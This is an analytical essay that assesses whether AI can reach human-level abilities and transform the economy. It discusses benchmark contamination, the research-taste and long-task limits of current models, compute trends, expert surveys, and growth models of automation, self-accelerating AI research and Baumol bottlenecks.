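AI in 2026 is much better at proving theorems than at housework, and it has not transformed the world. The third premise is that people can find and build artificial systems that do the work of human intelligence. Anyone who cites AI's record to support this premise has to argue from what AI has done to what it hasn't done yet.

Once AI has done something, we know that it is possible, even if later results disappoint. For example, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis on existing computers. But that result does not establish that an AI could run a hospital.

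A second argument is that critics have repeatedly said machines would never do something that machines later did. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat every human at chess unless it was generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 and could only play chess. Such failures make the next "never" less believable, especially if it rests on the same reason as the earlier ones. But they are weaker evidence than they seem. Hofstadter was wrong about how much intelligence chess requires, so Deep Blue's victory didn't bring general intelligence any closer. Machines also tend to acquire the easiest abilities first, so those that remain may be harder. Optimists have a bad record too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

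People also extrapolate trends, such as the growing length of software tasks that AI can finish. Such trends suggest that AI will gain the remaining abilities, but they can stop at any time.

The third premise has no date, so it does not depend on any trend continuing on schedule. Supporting it requires a reason to think that no barrier will stop AI from gaining the abilities it still lacks. AI's feats, and the failed predictions that it would never do certain things, provide some of that reason as long as the feats are real, which is doubtful for many benchmark scores.

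### Leaked answers and bad tests

A benchmark is contaminated if its questions or answers were in a model's training data. The model may then score well from memory rather than by solving the problems.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report on a public software project. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI, which selected the 500 problems, stopped reporting scores on them in February 2026.

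OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that a strong model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. Most of the flawed problems had tests that rejected correct work. One test required a function named "get_annotation", which wasn't mentioned in the problem description, so a programmer could fix the bug and still fail.

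Flaws like this make models look worse than they are. Leaks have the opposite effect, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID number to do this. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the problem description left out.

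The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a programmer without inside knowledge might score no higher than about 84%. Any score above that would mostly measure memory. The best models had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. Leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on it in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The 80.3% and the 30% add up to about 110%, so the best model must have passed some broken tasks, equal to at least a tenth of the benchmark. It could have done so through luck or memorization, or because the tests for some tasks were too lax.

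Competition can spoil a benchmark even if none of its contents leak. Landgrebe and Smith relate this to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart first stated about monetary policy. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies had privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company enters ten equally good versions, the top score will usually be about one and a half standard deviations above their average by chance alone.

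Landgrebe and Smith conclude that benchmarks give little support to claims about general abilities. That conclusion is fair for many published scores, but they concede that it does not show the abilities are missing.

### Answers that nobody had

A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when it was trained, so contamination of the training data cannot explain AI's new theorems. A company also cannot tune a false proof until Lean's kernel accepts it. AI companies choose which results to announce, but that hardly matters here, because one success is enough to show that something is possible.

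Newly written tests give a better idea of how often AI succeeds. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, without discarding any because AI found them easy. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, answered 98% correctly for less than $3 a problem. Without web access it still answered 92% correctly, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. Physicists have to know the literature too, so using this knowledge is fair unless the answers themselves had leaked. Chandra and colleagues cannot completely rule out a leak, because some of the specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions.

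Most of these problems extend known methods, and none requires a new theory. AI working alone has made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because physicists need a theory, a good question about it, and a way to turn that question into a calculation before they have anything to calculate. A test with definite answers covers only the calculation that follows.

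### What AI still does badly

AI may lack an ability because a barrier prevents it or just because the work is unfinished. The best evidence of a barrier would be a theorem proving that it exists. Without a theorem, we would expect a barrier to keep scores on a fixed task flat however much engineers changed the data, size and design of their systems.

Choosing what to research may be AI's most important weakness, because an AI that can't do it will need people to direct it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were at least two points apart and whose raters were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with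 the researchers about which proposal was better in 60% of these pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

The gap between models and experts is probably real, but the differences among the models mean very little. On 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the leading models that Baig and colleagues tested scored between 41% and 60%. For the same reason, the newer model that scored below chance in Sarah Wang's November rerun may not be worse than its predecessors, though the rerun is still evidence against quick improvement.

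A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the experts nor Fable 5 had enough basis for their judgements. By this reader's estimate, the experts spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web. The experts agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, and 68% of the time afterwards when they felt strongly confident.

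AI seems to be better at designing studies than at choosing questions. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models could design better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat an expert baseline at designing experiments. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers from 2026. The proposals shared the papers' topics and methods but rarely their concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from AI, rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked.

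None of this looks like a fixed barrier, since the results vary so much with the test. Slow feedback is still a reason to expect slow progress. A proof checker responds in seconds, but it may take years to find out that a research topic was a bad choice, so good training examples are scarce. People face the same slow feedback when they learn to judge research, though, and some of them get good at it.

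Newer AI models complete the same tasks much more reliably. In *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra*, Luu asked AI agents to write software for Zstd, a file compression format, using only its specification. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a fully correct program 63% of the time, or 77% with more effort, at a cost of $5.50. GPT-6 Astra did so more than 99% of the time for $1. Luu then gave agents the much larger job of writing a version of the document converter Pandoc. No set-up produced a fully correct program, even after about fourteen rounds of work.

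Long jobs are hard partly because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, will complete 100 steps without an error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. Noticing mistakes would help even more, and Bengio and colleagues list recovery from basic errors among the things leading models did badly. Real jobs also have standards that a test suite may not check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These are serious limits on what AI is worth today, but the Zstd result is the opposite of what we would expect if there were a barrier.

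Learning on the job is harder to assess. A new employee may keep improving for months, but a language model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. The model loses whatever it works out during a task unless it keeps notes or its developers retrain it. Retraining can damage old skills, as psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found with small neural networks in 1989. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces the damage but takes more computation.

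The games in ARC-AGI-3 test learning over a short period. R&D World reports that GPT-6 Astra finished levels in about half as many moves as the median person when special software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It did much worse without that software, so some of the weakness comes from how engineers store a model's memories. However, a game is very different from a year of office work, and researchers have few good measurements of learning over months, so there is less evidence either way about this weakness than about the others.

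Physical skill is further behind, as the 26% score in the household-chores competition suggests. In 1988 Moravec argued that people underestimate how hard perception and movement are because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Robots also have much less data to learn from, since the internet has an enormous amount of text but very little information about how an egg feels in the hand just before it breaks. They will have to gather much of that experience themselves, which is slow and expensive. But it must be possible for a small physical device to control a body, because a squirrel's brain does.

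### Trends that bend

Much of AI's progress has depended on a rapid increase in computing power. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year companies spend 2.5 times as much on AI hardware, each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, and better algorithms get three times as much out of it. Together, these multiply to about an elevenfold increase a year. They round this down to tenfold, which would compound to a factor of ten billion over a decade.

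The spending part of this trend cannot last that long. Growth of 2.5 times a year would multiply spending by more than 9,000 in ten years. Even if spending started at $100 billion a year, it would reach several times the world's present economic output. The other two factors could continue without it, but more slowly. Genewein and colleagues say the current approach to AI could also reach its "natural" limits by the end of the decade.

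Early in a trend, exponential growth is very hard to tell from an S-curve, which rises just as steeply at first and then levels off. A simple S-curve has the formula *L* / (1 + e^(−*kt*)), where *L* is the ceiling and *k* determines the speed. Far below the ceiling, it is almost the same as the exponential *L*·e^(*kt*). When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. When it has reached half, the exponential is twice as high.

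*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives examples of forecasts that were too high and too low. In the early 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, who has spent decades fitting S-curves to history, expected internet use to level off at about 72%, but in the United States it is now around 92%.

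Fisher and Severini mainly criticise the belief that transformative AI is inevitable. They point out that this belief puts pressure on companies to build it first. The trend then depends partly on people's confidence in it, because investors pay for the computing power that sustains it, and a loss of confidence could end it. This is a good objection to treating the trend as a law of nature, but it has no bearing on whether transformative AI is possible.

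Confidence in AI has collapsed before. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for a British research council, and British funding largely disappeared. American military funding for open-ended AI research also shrank in the 1970s. In the 1980s companies spent heavily on expert systems, which applied rules written by programmers, but the systems were expensive to maintain and the market collapsed late in the decade. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. They can last a decade, even after a decade of enthusiasm, and another could delay transformative AI for a long time.

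One early setback involved a real mathematical limit. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs about the perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. In its most basic form, a perceptron takes two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*, and 0 otherwise. No choice of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *t* will make it output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 in all other cases:

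- If both inputs are 0, the sum is 0. The output must be 0, so *t* cannot be negative.
- If only one input is 1, the output must be 1, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
- If both inputs are 1, the sum is *w*₁ + *w*₂, which is more than 2*t* and therefore more than *t*. The output is 1, but it should be 0.

Adding two more units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One detects whether at least one input is 1, the other detects whether both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Minsky and Papert's proof is still correct, but networks with extra layers can do what a single unit can't, so a limit on one method doesn't necessarily apply to others. Getting around such a limit can take a long time, though. An effective way of training networks with several layers became widely known only in 1986.

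### What researchers expect

Many researchers think today's methods are also limited. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered before the breakthroughs of 2026, and some may have changed their minds. Someone who agrees with them can still expect AGI to come from another approach.

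In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. But the 2023 respondents' date for full automation of every occupation was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that the researchers were guessing and that the wording of the question strongly affected their guesses. It also means that many of them gave a lot of weight to dates in the next century or later.

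Few researchers say that human-level AI will never arrive. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked when its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Of the 170 people who replied, 16.5% said it would never reach 90%, about 4% said it would never reach 50%, and only two people said it would never reach 10%. The sample was not very representative, however, because only 31% of those invited replied, and Fisher and Severini note that about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who think the subject is silly were probably less likely to answer.

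Human-level AI might also change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did, so a question about AI's effects is more relevant. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how important AI would be by 2040. The median answer was that it would be comparable to electricity or the car, one level below the kind of transformation this report considers.

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, which did not happen by 1985. Other forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would progress. For the years to 2030, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow down or stop, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

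## How AI could speed up economic growth

Even very capable AI might leave output growing at 2 or 3% a year, as computers and the internet did. Premise 4, that cheap, abundant intelligent work could change the economy on a revolutionary scale, therefore needs an explanation of how this would happen. Economists have studied two mechanisms: factories could make artificial workers, and artificial researchers could produce ideas faster than people do.

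### Workers that a factory can make

Economists often describe production with the equation

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α).

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and is about a third in practice. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Raising output tenfold would take a thousand times the capital. Machines also wear out, so a country that only bought more machines would eventually spend all its savings on replacements and stop growing. Rich countries have avoided this because better technology has made each worker about 2% more productive each year.

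Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, work out what changes if machines can do everything that workers do. In the simplest case, output becomes

*Y* = *MK* + *BL*,

where *M* is what a unit of capital produces in a year without human help and *B* is what a worker produces. Extra capital no longer brings diminishing returns, because it no longer has to wait for workers to use it.

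Suppose 100 workers each produce $50,000 worth of goods a year, and a robot that can do one worker's job costs $50,000. People save a quarter of all output and spend it on robots, a tenth of which wear out each year. In the first year they buy 25 robots. These raise the next year's output by a quarter, which pays for 31 more. After ten years there are about 500 robots, and output is six times what it was at the start. After twenty years it is about 27 times the starting level, although nobody has invented anything and there are still 100 workers.

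Growth in this economy settles at *sM* − *d*, where *s* is the share of output that people save and *d* is the share of robots that wear out each year. *M* is 1 in this example, so growth is 0.25 − 0.1, or 15% a year. If robots cost $25,000, *M* would be 2 and growth would be 40%. If they cost $250,000, output would double and then stop growing, because all savings would go to replacing worn-out robots. The mechanism therefore works only if robots are cheap as well as capable. If they keep getting cheaper, *M* and the growth rate keep rising.

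The workers may not share in this growth. In the example they still earn $50,000 each, but after twenty years their pay is less than 4% of total income. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise quickly if people remained better than robots at some things, or fall if people and robots had to compete for scarce land.

### Land, energy and expensive robots

In the first equation, if technology improves by 1% a year and the population is constant, long-run growth is 1% / (1 − α), where α is capital's share of income. Growth exceeds 1% because some of the extra output is invested in capital, which produces still more output. If α is a third, growth is 1.5% a year. If machines did all the work, the only inputs in fixed supply would be natural resources, such as the land, metal and energy that robots need. Owners of natural resources now receive less than 5% of income, so α could rise to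 0.95, and the same 1% improvement in technology would produce growth of 20% a year.

This calculation assumes that producers can always use a scarce resource more sparingly. If they needed a fixed amount of it for each unit of output, growth would stop when the supply ran out. Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is far away, since people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. At 20% a year, however, output grows 5,000-fold in 47 years. If energy use grew as fast as output, the economy would reach the limit fairly soon, but by then it would have grown far more than the 200-fold it grew between 1800 and 2000.

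In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones discuss a model in which α rises as machines take over more tasks. Machines have been doing so for two centuries, so the model implies that growth should have kept rising, but it was roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. They suggest that the tasks left to people held growth back because they were essential and hard to improve.

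Trammell and Korinek show how this could produce steady growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and output grows at a constant rate. Growth stops being steady only if machines can do all the tasks, or if tasks are automated faster than machines can be supplied to do them. The steady growth of the past is therefore a good reason not to expect explosive growth from partial automation, but it is weak evidence about full automation.

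Trammell and Korinek also argue that such machines won't always cost too much. As wages rise, a robot with a fixed price eventually becomes cheaper than hiring a worker. If wages grow by 2% a year, a robot that costs four times too much today will be worth buying in 70 years. That is slow, but premise 4 has no deadline. The argument fails if making robots takes a lot of human labour, because their price would then rise along with wages.

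### How research produces ideas

The other mechanism works through *A*, the level of technology. Most recent models use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes as

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

The left side is the speed at which technology improves. *L* is now the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology, δ*L*^λ / *A*^β. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can produce.

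Ideas become harder to find because people tend to find the easy ones first and can find each one only once. For example, AI researchers improved their models by removing duplicated text from the training data, and they cannot make the same gain again.

Technology can therefore grow at a constant rate only if the number of researchers also grows. For *L*^λ / *A*^β to stay constant, λ times the growth rate of *L* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*, so technology grows λ/β times as fast as the number of researchers. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that this ratio is about a third for the American economy, which means technology grows by 1% a year if the number of researchers grows by 3%. The number of researchers cannot grow that fast forever, since eventually everyone would be a researcher.

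AI could provide many more researchers. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Using Carlsmith's estimate that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, Trammell and Korinek calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers if the software were as good and efficient as a brain. That is about the number of human researchers in the world. The number that the chips could run has doubled about every ten months, and at that pace it would grow 64-fold in five years.

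### When research speeds itself up

AI research is a special case, because better AI can mean more researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed amount of computing power, *C*. Let *A* be the efficiency of the software. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*CA*)^λ × *A*^(1−β) = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β).

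Dividing by *A* again gives a growth rate of δ*C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β), in which only *A* changes over time. If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller than β, ideas become harder to find faster than the supply of researchers grows, and progress slows down. Research therefore accelerates itself if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1, which roughly means that doubling the research effort would more than double the efficiency of the software.

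*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated *r* for three areas of AI: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning. It measured research effort by the number of papers published in each area, and progress by how quickly the computation needed to train a model to a given standard fell. Its central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two areas included values well below 1, in one case as low as 0.38. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, uses an earlier estimate of about 1.25 for several kinds of software, including chess programs.

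Chan and colleagues use the averages of Ho and Whitfill's exponents, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to show how fast progress could become. Each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as at the start. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling would instead take 41% longer than the one before, and nine would take almost twenty years.

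The 17-month estimate is not very reliable, because it relies on a λ above 1. That means twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. They think the data can support a better estimate of the ratio *r* than of either exponent. But the speed also depends on the exponents. Halving both leaves *r* unchanged but lengthens the wait for a tenfold speed-up to about 32 months.

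### Reasons to doubt the estimates

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language research papers misses some of the work behind their progress. Chan and colleagues raise a more worrying problem, which is that computing power grew very quickly during the years in the data and some improvements help only large models. Some of the gains attributed to researchers in these estimates may therefore have been impossible without more chips.

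A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop the acceleration altogether. An AI company can run many more artificial researchers after a software improvement, but they all have to share the same computers to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at a leading company. If computing power stays fixed while the number of researchers grows, they would cut *r* to a third of its value, which lowers their highest estimate from 1.9 to about 0.6 and puts all the others below 1 too. Even this assumes that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. But researchers can already learn something about large models from experiments on very small ones, and AI might get better at choosing such experiments.

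A newer study, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), rejects the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Jones's equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which provides more artificial researchers, from capability, which lets them do a larger share of the work. If only efficiency improves, some tasks still have to wait for people, while AI that gains only capability has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. AI progress can therefore accelerate itself only if the returns on efficiency and capability are both above 1.

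Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and AI progress accelerates by itself in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mainly on how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerates in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency improvement, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out the shortage of computing power for experiments, which would make acceleration less likely.

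Jones's equation also has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls it implausible that doubling the number of researchers would always speed up progress by the same proportion. Even a billion researchers would have to wait for an experiment to end before reading its results. According to the article, automating research would probably still lead to a technological explosion.

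Nobody can tell from this evidence whether the true value of *r* is above or below 1. Self-accelerating AI research is a real possibility, but the case for premise 4 would be weak if it depended on that alone.

### From software to the whole economy

An *r* of 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software does not apply to the whole economy, where Bloom's ratio is only about a third. The two numbers measure different kinds of progress, since making a language model a thousand times as efficient does not produce a thousand times as many houses. Software also has an unusually short feedback loop, because a company can use an improved AI to do research almost at once, which it cannot do with a product such as an improved battery.

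Bloom's ratio may be too low for AI. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of three-fifths, which allows for a decline in researchers' average ability as more people entered the profession. Companies could avoid that decline by copying their best AI. Trammell and Korinek also calculate a ratio of about 5 for computer chips, although chip designers may have benefited from research in other industries.

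Research in the wider economy can still speed itself up by a longer route. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, and the machines do more research. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to *K*^ξ / *A*^β, where ξ measures how strongly research responds to capital. If capital grows in step with output, the first equation in this section makes *K* proportional to *A*^(1/(1−α)). Growth then keeps accelerating if

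ξ / (1 − α) > β.

Aghion and colleagues found this kind of condition, and Trammell and Korinek explain it. Suppose machines do all the research, so that ξ is 1, and β is 3, in keeping with Bloom's ratio. If α is a third, the left side is 1.5, so automating research alone does not make growth accelerate. If machines also do nearly all the production, so that α is 0.95, the left side is 20, which is more than enough for growth to accelerate.

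*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which discoveries in one make research in the others more productive. The whole network can exceed the threshold even if each sector falls short of it by itself. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments more broadly. It also describes a 2021 report by Tom Davidson, who compared many growth models and tentatively estimated a 30% chance that growth would exceed 30% a year this century, given sufficiently advanced AI.

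| Work | What machines take over | Result | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | A growing share of tasks in production and research | Anything from steady to explosive growth | Whether some essential tasks remain hard to improve |
| Davidson (2021) | Most human work | Explosive growth is plausible | Which growth models are right |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all tasks | Explosive growth in most standard models | Whether people can build up a stock of AI workers, as they do with machines |
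| Trammell and Korinek | Production, research or both | Much faster growth from automating production; less certain from research alone | How well machines replace workers, and how quickly ideas become harder to find |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of work in other sectors | Growth heads towards infinity within six years in a simple simulation | Whether recent trends in AI progress continue |

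Although their results differ, the models imply that growth becomes much faster if machines can replace workers almost everywhere and people can keep making more machines. They differ mostly on whether anything essential would be left for people to do. The six-year simulation gives the most dramatic result, but also the least reliable, because it extends recent trends far beyond the data.

Automation could also discourage companies from funding research, even if it makes discovery faster. A company pays for an invention because it expects to profit until a rival produces something better. If AI lets rivals do so almost immediately, the profits may disappear. Aghion and colleagues show that if inventing still requires some human work, this effect could slow growth or even end it. Governments could pay for research themselves, as they already do for much basic science.

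### Did growth accelerate for thousands of years?

Some economists see explosive growth as a return to an old pattern. Ord describes a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years, the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. Kremer argued that more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. If *P* is the population and *c* is a constant, then d*P*/d*t* = *cP*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A population that first doubled in 1,000 years would double again in 500 and then in 250, and would become infinite after 2,000 years.

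In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to historical estimates and calculated, partly as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The population on that day was about 8.3 billion. Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because people tended to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output no longer led to more people. AI could restore this feedback, since a richer economy can buy more computers and robots to do the work people do.

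Critics doubt that there was ever a smooth pattern of accelerating growth to restore. Population figures from before about 1700 are largely guesses. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that the evidence fits a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, at least as well as continuous acceleration. If he is right, history does not show that growth naturally speeds up, but it still shows that the growth rate can change greatly. That weaker point is enough to support Trammell and Korinek's claim that "we have no reason to insist that it cannot accelerate again".

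### A larger economy or a faster one

A technology can make an economy larger without permanently making it grow faster. Suppose output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, and over twenty years AI raises it to twice what it would have been, then has no further effect. Growth rises to 5.6% for those twenty years and then falls back to 2%. A permanent rise in growth from 2% to 3% is much less noticeable at first and takes 71 years to make output twice what it would have been. But the gain keeps growing, and after two centuries output is seven times what it would have been.

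Automating research alone might have a mostly temporary effect on growth. Under Trammell and Korinek's formula, it would raise the long-run growth of technology only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, assuming Bloom's ratio and a population that grows by 1% a year. But the temporary effect could be large. If the number of researchers rose 64-fold and then grew at its old rate, technology would eventually be about four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, since 64^(1/3) is 4. Trammell and Korinek add that the burst of growth might last long enough for the new researchers to develop machines that could do the rest of the work, in which case growth would stay high.

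The Industrial Revolution was a lasting rise in the growth rate, but a transition could be just as large without one. World output per person rose a little over thirtyfold between 1800 and 2000. Thirteen years of growth at 30% would multiply total output by 30, and if the population stayed about the same, output per person would rise by nearly as much as it did in those two centuries. That would be a revolution even if growth then stopped. A single doubling of output would be too small to count as one, though it would be a remarkable success for an ordinary technology.

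Premise 4 therefore doesn't require explosive growth to last long, and such growth almost certainly couldn't. Ord treats the infinities in these models as a sign that the equations stop being accurate at some point. He also shows that growth can keep accelerating without approaching infinity on a particular date, as it does if d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*. Whether AI progress accelerates depends heavily on how long each round of improvement takes. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each model were twice as good as the last and took three months to produce, AI would improve sixteenfold every year, but that rate wouldn't increase. For the rate to rise without limit, developers would have to keep shortening the rounds towards zero.

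Not all economists who work on these models expect rapid growth soon. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, considers modest, substantial and extreme change by 2030. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth.

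## The objection that bottlenecks and slow adoption will keep growth ordinary

Growth explodes in economists' models mainly when machines can do almost every task. Many economists expect that some essential tasks will still need people, and that these tasks will be bottlenecks, limiting total output however cheap the other tasks become. If AI could design houses and handle the paperwork for free, builders still could not finish more houses than the available electricians could wire.

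AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found that forecasts of AI's effect on growth over the next decade range from an extra 0.1% a year to an extra 30% a year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes this disagreement largely to bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do. But Premise 4 has no deadline, so a temporary bottleneck does not refute it, even one that lasts fifty years.

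### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries whose productivity grows quickly often shrink as a share of the economy. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes to perform a Haydn piece as it did in Haydn's time, while a factory worker produces far more than before. Musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise along with everyone else's, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it also affects nursing, teaching and haircuts.

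As spending shifts towards the slow industries, they make up more of the economy, and overall growth slows towards theirs. Aghion and colleagues show that this can keep growth steady even when automation is nearly complete.

### What happens when AI makes tasks free

How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is 0, production needs tasks in fixed proportions, as a pair of shoes needs a left and a right. If σ is 1 or more, doing unlimited amounts of even one task would raise output without limit. Economists who worry about bottlenecks assume a value between 0 and 1.

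Suppose that all tasks are equally important and σ is 0.5. Output is then

*Y* = 1 / (average of 1/*x*),

where *x* is the amount of each task that gets done, starting at 1. If AI makes a fraction *s* of the tasks free, the economy can have as much of them as it likes, so 1/*x* falls to zero for those tasks. The average falls to 1 − *s*, and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*). It doubles if AI makes half the tasks free, and rises 10 times at 90% and 100 times at 99%.

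This assumes that people who lose their tasks to AI do nothing else. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as many workers, and output rises to 1/(1 − *s*)² times its original level.

| Tasks that AI makes free | σ = 0.5, nothing else changes | σ = 0.5, workers move | σ = 0.3, workers move | Fixed proportions, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
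| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 27 | 10 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 720 | 100 |

*Output as a multiple of its starting level.*

The example partly supports the objection. An AI that did half of all tasks perfectly and for free might only double output. If that doubling took twenty years, it would add about 3.5% a year. Growth would also slow over time. If half the tasks improved by 30% a year, the other half never improved and workers stayed on the same tasks, output would grow by 13% in the first year but by less than 2% in the eleventh.

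However, a limit on output can be very high. If workers move to the remaining tasks and σ is 0.5, AI would match the thirtyfold rise in world output per person between 1800 and 2000 by making 82% of tasks free. It would take 91% if σ is 0.3, and 97% if production needs tasks in fixed proportions. So tasks that AI will never do rule out a transformation only if they make up a fairly large part of the economy.

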